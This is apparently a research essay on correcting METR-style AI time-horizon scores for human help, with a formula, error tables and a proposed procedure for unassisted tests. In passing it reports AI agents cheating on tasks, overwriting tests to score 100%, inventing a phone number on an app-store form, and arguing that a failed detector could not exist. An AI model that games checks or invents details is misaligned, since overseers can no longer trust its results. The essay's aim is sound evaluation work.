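5. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

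The calculation doesn't include the agent's working time. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Repeating easy work doesn't raise the horizon, since METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of solving a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

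The curve has this formula:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

P(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. The horizon h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and the slope b sets how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 0.6, the agent succeeds on 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

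### The correction formula

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In METR's formula, the log-odds are b(log2 h − log2 t). Suppose that help adds the same amount, d, to the log-odds at every task length. They become

b(log2 h − log2 t) + d = b(log2(h × 2^(d/b)) − log2 t)

This is the same curve, but the help has multiplied the horizon h by 2^(d/b). Dividing the assisted horizon by that factor gives the unassisted one.

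Suppose an agent has a reported horizon of 10 hours, but someone helped it during the runs. In a test, this kind of help raises its success rate from 40% to 57%, which doubles the odds of success. So d is the natural logarithm of 2, or 0.69. If b is 0.6, the multiplier is 2^(0.69/0.6), or about 2.2, and the agent's unassisted horizon is about 4.5 hours.

The answer depends on the slope. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found 80% horizons about five times shorter than the 50% ones, implying a slope of about 0.6. Newer models can have flatter curves. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) puts Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours for 50% success and, before any adjustment for noise, about 70 minutes for 80%. Its slope is therefore about 0.41, and doubling its odds of success would multiply its horizon by 3.2. When METR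 fitted one slope to all models, the slope was about 0.58 and the curves predicted held-out tasks better, so a shared slope is safer for a correction. METR writes its formula with natural logarithms, so its slopes have to be multiplied by 0.69 before they go into the formula above.

The value of d is usually the weakest part of the calculation. If the 40% and the 57% each came from 100 runs, all on different tasks, the margin of error would put the multiplier anywhere from about 1.2 to 4.2 and the unassisted horizon anywhere from 2.4 to 8.7 hours. Repeating the same few tasks wouldn't narrow the range much. Nguyen and Fithian found that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, whereas independent runs would have agreed in about 60%.

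This consistency also makes it easy to overestimate the effect of help. Suppose an agent behaves like GPT-5 and always solves a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solves another third, and solves the rest half the time. If help doubles the odds of success only on those uncertain tasks, the agent's success rate on them rises from 50% to 67%, but its overall rate rises to just 56%, also from 50%. The horizon grows by 29%, not 120%. Evaluators should therefore measure d on all the tasks, including ones that seem hopeless or trivial.

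Cuadron and Gupta measured the effect of one kind of help, failure messages, which multiplied the odds of completing a chain by 1.05 to 2.5, depending on the model. With a slope of 0.6, those gains would multiply a horizon by 1.05 to 2.9. This is only a rough guide, because their chains aren't METR's tasks.

### When help matters more on long tasks

On a longer task, a human has more chances to save the run with a correction, so the value of the help, d, may grow with task length. The multiplier is still 2^(d/b), but d must then be the value for tasks as long as the assisted horizon.

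Suppose an agent has an unassisted horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.6. Help adds nothing to the log-odds of success on 15-minute tasks, but its effect grows by 0.2 each time the task length doubles, reaching 0.6 on two-hour tasks. This help raises the horizon to 5.7 hours. Someone who measured the help on two-hour tasks and assumed it was constant would predict only four hours. Working backward from 5.7 hours with the same assumption gives an unassisted horizon of 2.8 hours, which is 40% too high. The 80% horizon rises only from 24 to 31 minutes, because the help adds little on short tasks.

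Human help that prevents careless mistakes on very short tasks might lower an agent's headline 50% time horizon. As an experiment, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The curve has only two parameters, and a few failures on easy tasks had been keeping it flat. Without those failures the curve became steeper, which almost doubled the 80% horizon but shortened the 50% one. Reporting both horizons, along with the success rates for each range of task lengths, would make this effect visible.

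The formula also fails where longer human times don't mean harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. An agent can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A little help could produce the first jump. Outside that range, the relationship between human time and difficulty is close to a straight line, so the formula works better for recent agents, at least up to about 30 hours, the longest the tasks covered.

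Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model also gives each AI an ability score in log-odds, and constant help adds d to that score. Reporting d next to the corrected hours lets readers see the size of the help without relying on the conversion to hours.

### Human influence in METR's own procedure

METR's agents get no messages during a run, but people make decisions before and after it. Some of these raise the horizon and others lower it:

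| What people do | Likely effect on the horizon | Does it also affect the human times? |
|---|---|---|
| Write clear, self-contained tasks | Small if it helps both sides equally | Yes, contractors generally get the same instructions |
| Choose and adjust the harness | Raises it | No |
| Restart runs after a fault | None if they ignore results; raises it if they mostly restart failures | No |
| Fix or remove confusing tasks | Raises it if agents had failed them unfairly | Yes, if contractors were confused too |
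| Strike out successes won by cheating | Lowers it | No |
| Check that agents had enough tokens | Raises it if METR then allows more | No |

Clearer instructions can help both a person and an agent without changing the agent's measured time horizon. Suppose a vague task takes a person four hours, and an agent with a two-hour horizon solves it 35% of the time. After someone rewrites the instructions, the person needs two hours and the agent succeeds 50% of the time. Both results fit the same curve of success rate against human time, so the horizon doesn't change. It would change if the new instructions didn't help the person and the agent equally.

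METR chooses the harness and makes changes to deal with spurious failures on a small set of development tasks, then runs the agent on a separate, larger set. This is good practice because nobody can tune the harness to the tasks that produce the score. The choice of harness can still affect the score. When METR moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to another system, Inspect, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes and GPT-4o's fell from 9.2 to 6.0. Some of that is noise between runs, but GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria.

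Restarts are harder to assess. METR says it often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Its description of the procedure includes no rule for which runs to repeat, so anyone copying the method should add one.

When METR's reviewers confirm that an agent has cheated, they rescore the run. If they changed one success in ten to a failure at every task length, the time horizon would fall by about 23%, assuming a slope of 0.6. METR also found that maintainers reject about half of the patches that pass the tests, which suggests that checking quality as well as cheating would lower the horizon much further.

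People also decide which tasks are in the suite. In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, agents could easily cheat or the scoring had errors. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the tasks and random noise. The revisions weren't aimed at a particular agent, but they moved some horizons about as much as help that doubles the odds of success.

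### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR was warning that its task suite couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. On November 20, Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks to the suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

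Faisal gives no interval for the work-week figure. METR's intervals have often extended a factor of two in each direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon between 20 and 80 hours.

The doubling time also lets us express help as months of progress. With a slope of 0.6, help that doubles the odds of success multiplies the horizon by 2.2, which would otherwise take about four months at the current rate. A company that hides that much help can report a horizon of 40 hours for an agent whose horizon without help is 18 hours.

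In addition to their weaker results on designing evaluations, agents fell short of people at another task that requires judgment, scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. Developers can train models on work that a program can check, such as code and math, but training is harder when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm. If a person makes the judgment calls in a project and the agent does the checkable work, a time horizon measured on checkable tasks doesn't show whether the agent could do the whole project.

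The gap between time horizons on benchmarks and in ordinary work may be much larger than any plausible correction for help. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates horizons at 80% success from benchmark scores and compares them with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. The benchmark estimates were 33 and 41 times longer. With a slope of 0.6, help would have to multiply the odds of success by about 20 to produce a 33-fold difference, enough to raise a 50% success rate to 95%. A more likely explanation is that ordinary work is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam's figures depend on converting one benchmark measure into another, so they aren't a direct test of METR's results.

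### How help compares with other errors

METR's analysis from March 2026 estimated the size of several errors in the time horizon. In November, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The table compares their estimates with help that doubles the odds:

| Source of error or change | Effect on the 50% horizon | Source |
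|---|---|---|
| Help that doubles the odds, with a slope of 0.6 | 2.2 times longer | Formula above |
| A different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| Human times that are all wrong by the typical difference between people | A factor of 2.3 either way | ErnestScribbler |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% longer | ErnestScribbler |
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% shorter for recent models | METR |
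| Using only private tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% shorter for Opus 4.6 | METR |
| Correcting for noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, possibly 0–60% | METR |

Doubling the odds therefore has about the same effect as the largest errors on the list. Smaller amounts of help would be hard to notice. If help raises success from 50% to 55%, the horizon grows by about 26%, well within METR's usual interval.

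Human help matters even when the interval is wide. METR calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs, which shows how much the result depends on the tasks it happened to use. If every run had help, every resample would include it, and the whole interval would be too high.

Help matters most when people compare agents. Two agents that attempt the same tasks share any errors in the human times, so those errors partly cancel, but the error from help that only one agent received does not. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main authors, listed its limitations for METR. He said the intervals for comparisons between models are a bit smaller than those for single horizons, but that it still makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

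The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Equal help for every model wouldn't change the doubling time, because all the horizons would grow by the same factor, but help that increases over time would make it look shorter. If the true doubling time is 3.6 months and, over a year, developers go from giving no help to giving enough to double the odds of success, the apparent doubling time would be 2.7 months.

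*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes four statistical models that fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. Removing the effect of human help from past results wouldn't show which of them is right.

Kwa also noted that none of METR's tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person. A three-year horizon would therefore not show whether an agent needed a manager's feedback along the way. METR studies people and agents together in separate experiments, such as its pilot with Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, which measured a speedup instead of a horizon. Kwa warned against converting between speedups and horizons without data on the time people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code. An agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways, so that each intervention takes longer.

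### Biases that understate agents

Several errors lower the measured time horizon, whereas human help raises it. The easiest to test for is a token budget that is too small. If an agent runs out of tokens on a task it would have finished, METR's check may detect the problem, but an evaluator without such a check would record an ordinary failure. If the budget caused one in ten failures at every task length, removing the limit would raise the horizon by 29%, assuming a slope of 0.6. Evaluators can estimate how many failures the budget caused by giving a sample of the unfinished runs more tokens.

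The human times can also make agents look worse. METR ignores contractors' failed attempts but counts agents' failures against them. Suppose one contractor finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six. METR records two hours, although a typical person might need longer. Kwa defends the choice by saying that contractors often failed for irrelevant reasons. That is a fair concern, but ignoring every failure is as much an assumption as counting every one. ErnestScribbler's estimate of a 28–47% increase shows how much the choice could matter.

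Other choices about human times favor agents. The contractors start without context, and Kwa says they are also slower than top engineers would be. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It used estimates for the rest, and in March it found that 20% of such estimates are probably off by more than a factor of four.

The selection of tasks can also bias a time horizon in either direction. METR mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two, which could understate the horizon by leaving out long tasks that agents can already do easily. But companies train models extensively on work that a program can grade, so any benchmark with automatic grading may overstate how well agents do other work.

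A 50% success rate may not be a fair standard at every task length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that agents are probably catching up with people faster than METR's trend suggests, because METR holds them to the same success rate on short and long tasks, even though people's success rates also tend to fall as tasks get longer. The post concedes that its estimates depend heavily on the human data, so it makes a stronger case for timing more people than for any particular horizon.

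Measured time horizons seem to underestimate agents most on large projects. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a member of METR's staff, cites agents that wrote a browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' measured horizons would suggest. But Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser both had human help that METR's tasks don't allow. The agents in MirrorCode had no such help, but they had an original program to copy, so their success doesn't imply a weeks-long horizon on jobs without one.

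## Running and reporting an unassisted test

Correcting a time horizon for human help requires an estimate of how often the agent would have succeeded without it. Measuring this directly is usually better than estimating it afterwards, but evaluators first have to decide what counts as success without help. There is no agreed definition, so the following one is a proposal. A run is an unassisted success if:

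- people fixed and disclosed the task, instructions, tools, budget and acceptance rule before the run began;
- from then on, nobody gave the agent task-specific information or made choices for it;
- the system selected its own final answer; and
- the graders accepted that answer without anyone repairing it.

### Why each condition is there

Evaluators have to settle the setup before the test because any later change can be a response to the agent's work, like the tests that Carlini wrote after watching his agents fail. Even a change with no technical content can help the agent. An evaluator who extends the deadline only when a draft looks weak, or relaxes the acceptance rule for a near miss, gives the agent a second chance. Evaluators also have to disclose the setup, because the result applies only to jobs that come with the same material.

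The definition rules out making choices for the agent as well as giving it information, so even a reply of "2" counts as help if it picks one of two designs.

A system that makes several attempts can meet the third condition, but only if it chooses the final answer itself, because a customer may have nobody to make that choice.

An answer that needed repair doesn't count, because the agent left that work undone. What an accepted answer shows depends on the standard for accepting it. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) describes an agent that built a simple breathing-exercise app and published it in Apple's App Store. Apple approved the app although its sound switch did nothing and its store screenshots had visible formatting errors. Apple's approval is the right test of whether an agent can get an app published, but testing whether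 the agent can build a working app requires someone to try every switch. The acceptance rule should also state whether answers copied from the web count.

### Permission clicks, crashes, safety stops and questions

The agent in the App Store project took about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, and Apple's decision came ten days later. People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these to Apple's rules or to infrastructure, including a crash in the harness (OpenClaw) and security dialogs that Apple doesn't let software click. The fifth came when the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier. A team member suggested reusing them, and the agent then found a stored access key that let it continue.

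Kapoor and colleagues count only the fifth intervention against the agent. By the proposed definition, it makes the project an assisted success. The agent already had the information, but without the reminder it might have stayed stuck. The other kinds of event need rules too:

| Event | Can still be unassisted | Not unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| Permission click | A policy written beforehand determined the answer | A person judged whether the action was a good idea |
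| Infrastructure repair | It restored the agent's saved state and added nothing about the task | It fixed something the agent had broken, or came with advice |
| Safety stop | An automatic block in the product refused one action, and the agent carried on | A person stopped the run, whether or not they resumed it later |
| Question from the agent | Software sent a standard reply, such as "Nobody is available" | A person answered it |

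The easiest way to handle permission clicks is to let software apply the policy. If a platform requires a person, that person can click without commenting. A refusal based on the person's own judgment is help, because the agent learns from it that its plan was bad.

These rules are stricter than the ones METR uses to look for dangerous abilities. In its guidelines for drawing out a model's full capabilities, METR (2024) separates "real" failures from "spurious" ones, which are easy to fix and unrelated to ability. Spurious failures include software bugs and cases where the agent waits for approval before continuing or submits an answer without checking it. Evaluators may fix a spurious failure and continue the run, repeat the run, or count it as a success. That makes sense for estimating what a model could do after small improvements. But someone who leaves an agent to work overnight is using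 it without those improvements, so a run that stops to wait for approval counts as a failure here.

A safety stop should count as an unsuccessful run but be reported on its own line. Each stop lowers the score, so an evaluator with a stake in the score has a reason to hesitate. It's better to let someone without a stake decide when to stop a run.

Discouraging an agent from asking questions can lead it to invent information. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it, though it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs without penalty. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up, and the researchers suspect that their instructions may have encouraged this. The instructions for an unassisted test should therefore allow the agent to stop and report that it can't continue. Stopping is still a failure, but it is much less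 harmful than finishing with invented details.

### The procedure

1. Preregister the test. Publish a dated plan with the exact claim, the tasks, the budget, the acceptance rule, and the rules for reruns and human acts. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting scheme for AI evaluations, includes a similar plan, along with readiness checks that outsiders can verify before the test starts. Fix the number of runs as well. Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and an evaluator stops as soon as at least half of the runs have succeeded. In 30% of such tests, the evaluator will stop after one run and report 100%. In an example protocol for testing dangerous autonomy, METR (2024) allows extra rounds of runs to narrow the result, but with a statistical correction for stopping early.
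2. Rehearse on other tasks, then freeze the harness. Gorinova and colleagues want every leaderboard entry to state the model, the harness version, the dataset version and a hash of the environment, a short code that changes if any file does. The reasoning setting belongs on the list too, because it can change the results even when the model and the code stay the same. Save copies of any websites the tasks depend on. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 13 of 46 browser tasks in one benchmark had broken because the live sites had changed.
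3. Log every human act. Each entry in the assistance log should give the time, the person, their exact words or actions, what they had seen of the run, whether the agent had asked for help, and the minutes they spent, including time spent watching. If people can reach the agent only through the harness, software can record their messages automatically. The log should also include preparation, which took about eight person-hours for the App Store project.
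4. Grade blind. The graders shouldn't know which runs had help or whether a person or an agent did the work.
5. Publish the transcripts, including those of failed runs. If the code is confidential, let an outside auditor read them. METR suggests that a third party read the transcripts to confirm that evaluators classified the failures correctly. In an unassisted test, the auditor should check the successes just as carefully, because hidden help would inflate those.

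### Kirgis and colleagues' test of research agents

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) followed much of this procedure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to grade the results as they would a conference submission. One question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become unreliable. In each of the two main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw with six days and $3,000 for model fees. The unpublished papers' authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

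The researchers documented three interventions. They fixed a bug in OpenClaw, gave the agents another 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly. After the fix, the harness reset the session whenever the bug occurred and pointed the agent back to its project files. This happened 14 times in one run and 5 times in the other. The resets erased some of the agents' working memory and did not help with their research, so they count as infrastructure repairs. The extra day and the request for clearer writing were responses to the agents' drafts, so an accepted paper would have counted as an assisted success. Both papers failed even with this help, which makes the negative result more convincing.

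One positive finding of the study was that the agents did all of the engineering without human help. They managed rented processors, ran hundreds of experiments and solved every technical problem except the OpenClaw bug. In a survey before the runs, 9 of 11 respondents had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Collecting such predictions is a useful addition to preregistration because it shows how surprising a result was. But the study had no separate acceptance rule for the engineering, so the engineering finding describes what happened in a few runs and isn't a success rate.

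The reviewers could not grade blind because they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. This could have made them harsher. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because both papers also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit and the agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance.

The study departed from the procedure in two other ways. First, the team rehearsed with the same two research questions it used in the main runs, and it changed the harness after the rehearsals. Kirgis and colleagues say they made only changes that would help with machine-learning research in general, but if the agents had succeeded, a skeptic could have asked for a repeat with new questions. Second, the agents had no option to give up, which may have led one to write a paper arguing that the detector it had failed to build couldn't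 exist.

Kirgis and colleagues also point out a kind of help that is easy to remove: telling an agent to continue when it stops early. The leaderboard for PostTrainBench, a benchmark where agents train small language models, notes that someone intervened in this way each time GPT-5.5 stopped early. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol, they automated this job. If any budget was left, another model reviewed the paper and the harness sent the review back to the agent. Because the loop ran without a person, it was part of the system under test.

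### A report form and ten example runs

Suppose a company tests an agent on ten programming tasks that would each take a person about two hours. Reviewers end up accepting the work from six runs. But in one of them a developer told the agent which file to look at, in another someone rewrote the prompt partway through, and in a third an engineer spent 25 minutes repairing the code after the reviewers had first rejected it. The company could report the test like this:

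| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and fixed conditions | Link to the dated plan, with model and harness versions |
| Runs started | 10 |
| Unassisted successes | 3 (30%, with a 95% interval of 11% to 60%) |
| Assisted successes | 2 (one hint, one rewritten prompt) |
| Repaired successes | 1 |
| Failures | 4 (the agent reported one of them itself) |
| Safety stops | 0 |
| Human minutes | 240 preparing, 50 during the runs, 25 repairing, 100 grading |
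| Model and computing cost | $200 |

"Reviewers accepted 60% of the agent's work" would be true but misleading. The form also shows that people spent 75 minutes helping and repairing, or 25 minutes for each of the three additional accepted results if all three needed the help. For two-hour tasks, that may be worthwhile for a team whose developers are at their desks anyway.

The 95% interval comes from the Wilson formula. For k successes in n runs, its limits are

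(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84)

With k = 3 and n = 10, this gives 11% and 60%. The more familiar method, the success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 2% to 58%. It does worse when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%. For 0 successes in 10 runs, it gives 0% to 0%, as if the agent could never succeed, while Wilson gives 0% to 28%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations for this reason. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that, with 15 data points, Wilson's 95% intervals contained the true rate 95.6% of the time, compared with only 69.4% for intervals from the bootstrap, a common method that resamples the data.

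Ten runs are too few to say much. If 30 of 100 runs succeeded, the interval would be 22% to 40%.

### Why 30% may be too low

The interval accounts for random variation between runs but not for uncertainty about the effect of the help. The agent might have finished some of the assisted runs alone, in which case counting them all as failures would understate its unassisted success rate. If q is the average probability that the two assisted runs would have succeeded without help, the best estimate of that rate is (3 + 2q)/10. This is 30% if neither run could have succeeded and 50% if both would have.

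The repaired run doesn't affect this range, because the reviewers saw the agent's own answer and rejected it. If the original prompt had already led to a failed attempt before someone rewrote it, that run is also a known failure, and the upper limit falls to 40%. The range also assumes that nobody helped in the four failed runs. If someone did, bad advice may have spoiled a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

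To allow for luck as well, the company can take the lower Wilson limit for 3 successes and the upper limit for 5, which gives 11% to 76%. This range is so wide that the company learns very little from the test about how the agent would do alone.

People usually step in when a run is going badly, so the two assisted runs probably had no better chance of succeeding alone than the other eight, of which three succeeded. If so, q is at most 3/8, which narrows the estimate to between 30% and 37.5%. Leaving out the assisted runs and reporting 3 of 8 gives the top of this range. The assumption fails if people helped the most promising runs, for example to get a good demonstration.

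If the harness saved the agent's state before each intervention, the company can continue both runs from there several times without help. Suppose 2 of 10 continuations succeed for the run with the hint, and 4 of 10 for the run with the rewritten prompt. The estimate becomes (3 + 0.2 + 0.4)/10, or 36%. It's simpler to avoid the problem by deciding before the test which runs may get help and closing the message channel for the others.

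The 30% could also be too high, if someone helped without logging it. No formula can correct for that.

### How existing proposals compare

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from Zhu and colleagues, covers part of this procedure. It mainly checks whether a benchmark's tasks and grading are sound. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with tasks in seven, grading in seven, and reporting in all ten. In a customer-service benchmark, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks because those tasks were impossible by design and the correct outcome was to change nothing. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could overwrite the tests and score 100%. An evaluator should run such checks before setting an acceptance rule. But the checklist has no item for logging human help, so a benchmark could pass every check even if someone coached the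 agent.

Ganhotra wants an audit trail that lists requirements the tests assume but the task descriptions omit, and records how much uncertainty remains. It would show the human work in the benchmark, but not what people did during a particular run. Companies could add that information by attaching the report form to the audit trail.

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates. A developer would submit an agent to an independent body with evidence that it operates at no higher than a certain level of autonomy. The body would run its own private tests and then issue a certificate for that agent in a particular environment. The certificate would set only an upper limit on autonomy, so it wouldn't be evidence that the agent succeeds when left alone. A change to the agent's model, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the same rule should apply to an unassisted success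 rate.

Kapoor and colleagues' advice for one-off evaluations on real projects is the closest to the procedure here. They recommend stating what the test measures, documenting interventions, releasing logs, monitoring the agent in real time, rehearsing, and reporting costs. They found that almost every published evaluation of this kind lacked at least one important element, such as public logs or a record of interventions. Unlike an unassisted test, their evaluations aim to find the most an agent can do, so they let people clear obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. They warn that poor records of this help can make an agent look more autonomous than it was.

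Their own survey shows why the records need detail. It labels the human role "Monitoring" in the C compiler project and "Setup-only" in Cursor's browser. "Monitoring" leaves out the tests and tools that Carlini built when his agents ran into trouble. "Setup-only" is fair for the week-long browser run but not for the whole project, which people had worked on for weeks.

### Human employees get help too

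One objection to the definition is that it holds agents to a standard that few employees could meet. New developers ask colleagues questions and have their code reviewed. If a person would also have failed without an answer, it seems unfair to blame the agent for failing.

A fair comparison between agents and people gives the agents as much help as the human baseline had. For METR's time horizons, the people had very little help. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the contractors worked in the same software environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and excluded attempts that used banned AI tools. An agent that works alone on these tasks therefore gets roughly equal treatment.

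In other tests, people may have had more support, so the report needs to state the conditions for both the people and the AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, covers the resources that human participants had and any differences between the human test and the AI test. Coding evaluations could adopt the same two items.

Suppose people complete 80% of a set of tasks when they can question a manager and 60% when they can't, while an agent completes 60% with the manager and 30% without. The agent is 20 points behind when both have the manager and 30 points behind when neither does. If an evaluator gave the manager only to the agent, both would score 60%. The evaluator could keep the help equal by having the manager answer written questions from a fixed fact sheet without knowing who was asking. The report could also give the number of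 questions and the minutes spent on each side.

Sometimes people don't need to ask because they already know something the agent can't find out. Under METR's guidelines, this is a flaw in the task. The right response is to add the missing information to the instructions and rerun the test, rather than give it to the agent partway through.

Equal help makes a comparison fair, but the runs are still assisted. A manager choosing between an agent and a new employee should look at results with equal help, while someone who wants to leave an agent running over a weekend needs results without help.

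### Agents that work well with people

The other objection is that isolation may understate the abilities of agents that work well with people. An agent that could do excellent work once someone answered one sensible question could score zero when nobody does. Kapoor and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude Code and Codex tried to train a small neural network to work like a general-purpose computer. Working alone, both agents cheated and failed. With human guidance, Claude Code succeeded, and the network could even do a kind of calculation it hadn't seen in training. A report of only the unassisted result would have omitted this success.

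Unassisted tests don't measure how well an agent uses advice, which is a good reason to report assisted results as well, ideally from a separate evaluation that looks for the least help an agent needs. The definition of unassisted success should still be strict, because skill at using advice doesn't help an agent when nobody is there to give any. If developers train agents only to maximize unassisted success, the agents may learn to guess in cases where they should ask. To guard against this, evaluators can include some tasks that are impossible without a human decision, and give credit only when the agent stops and says which decision it needs.
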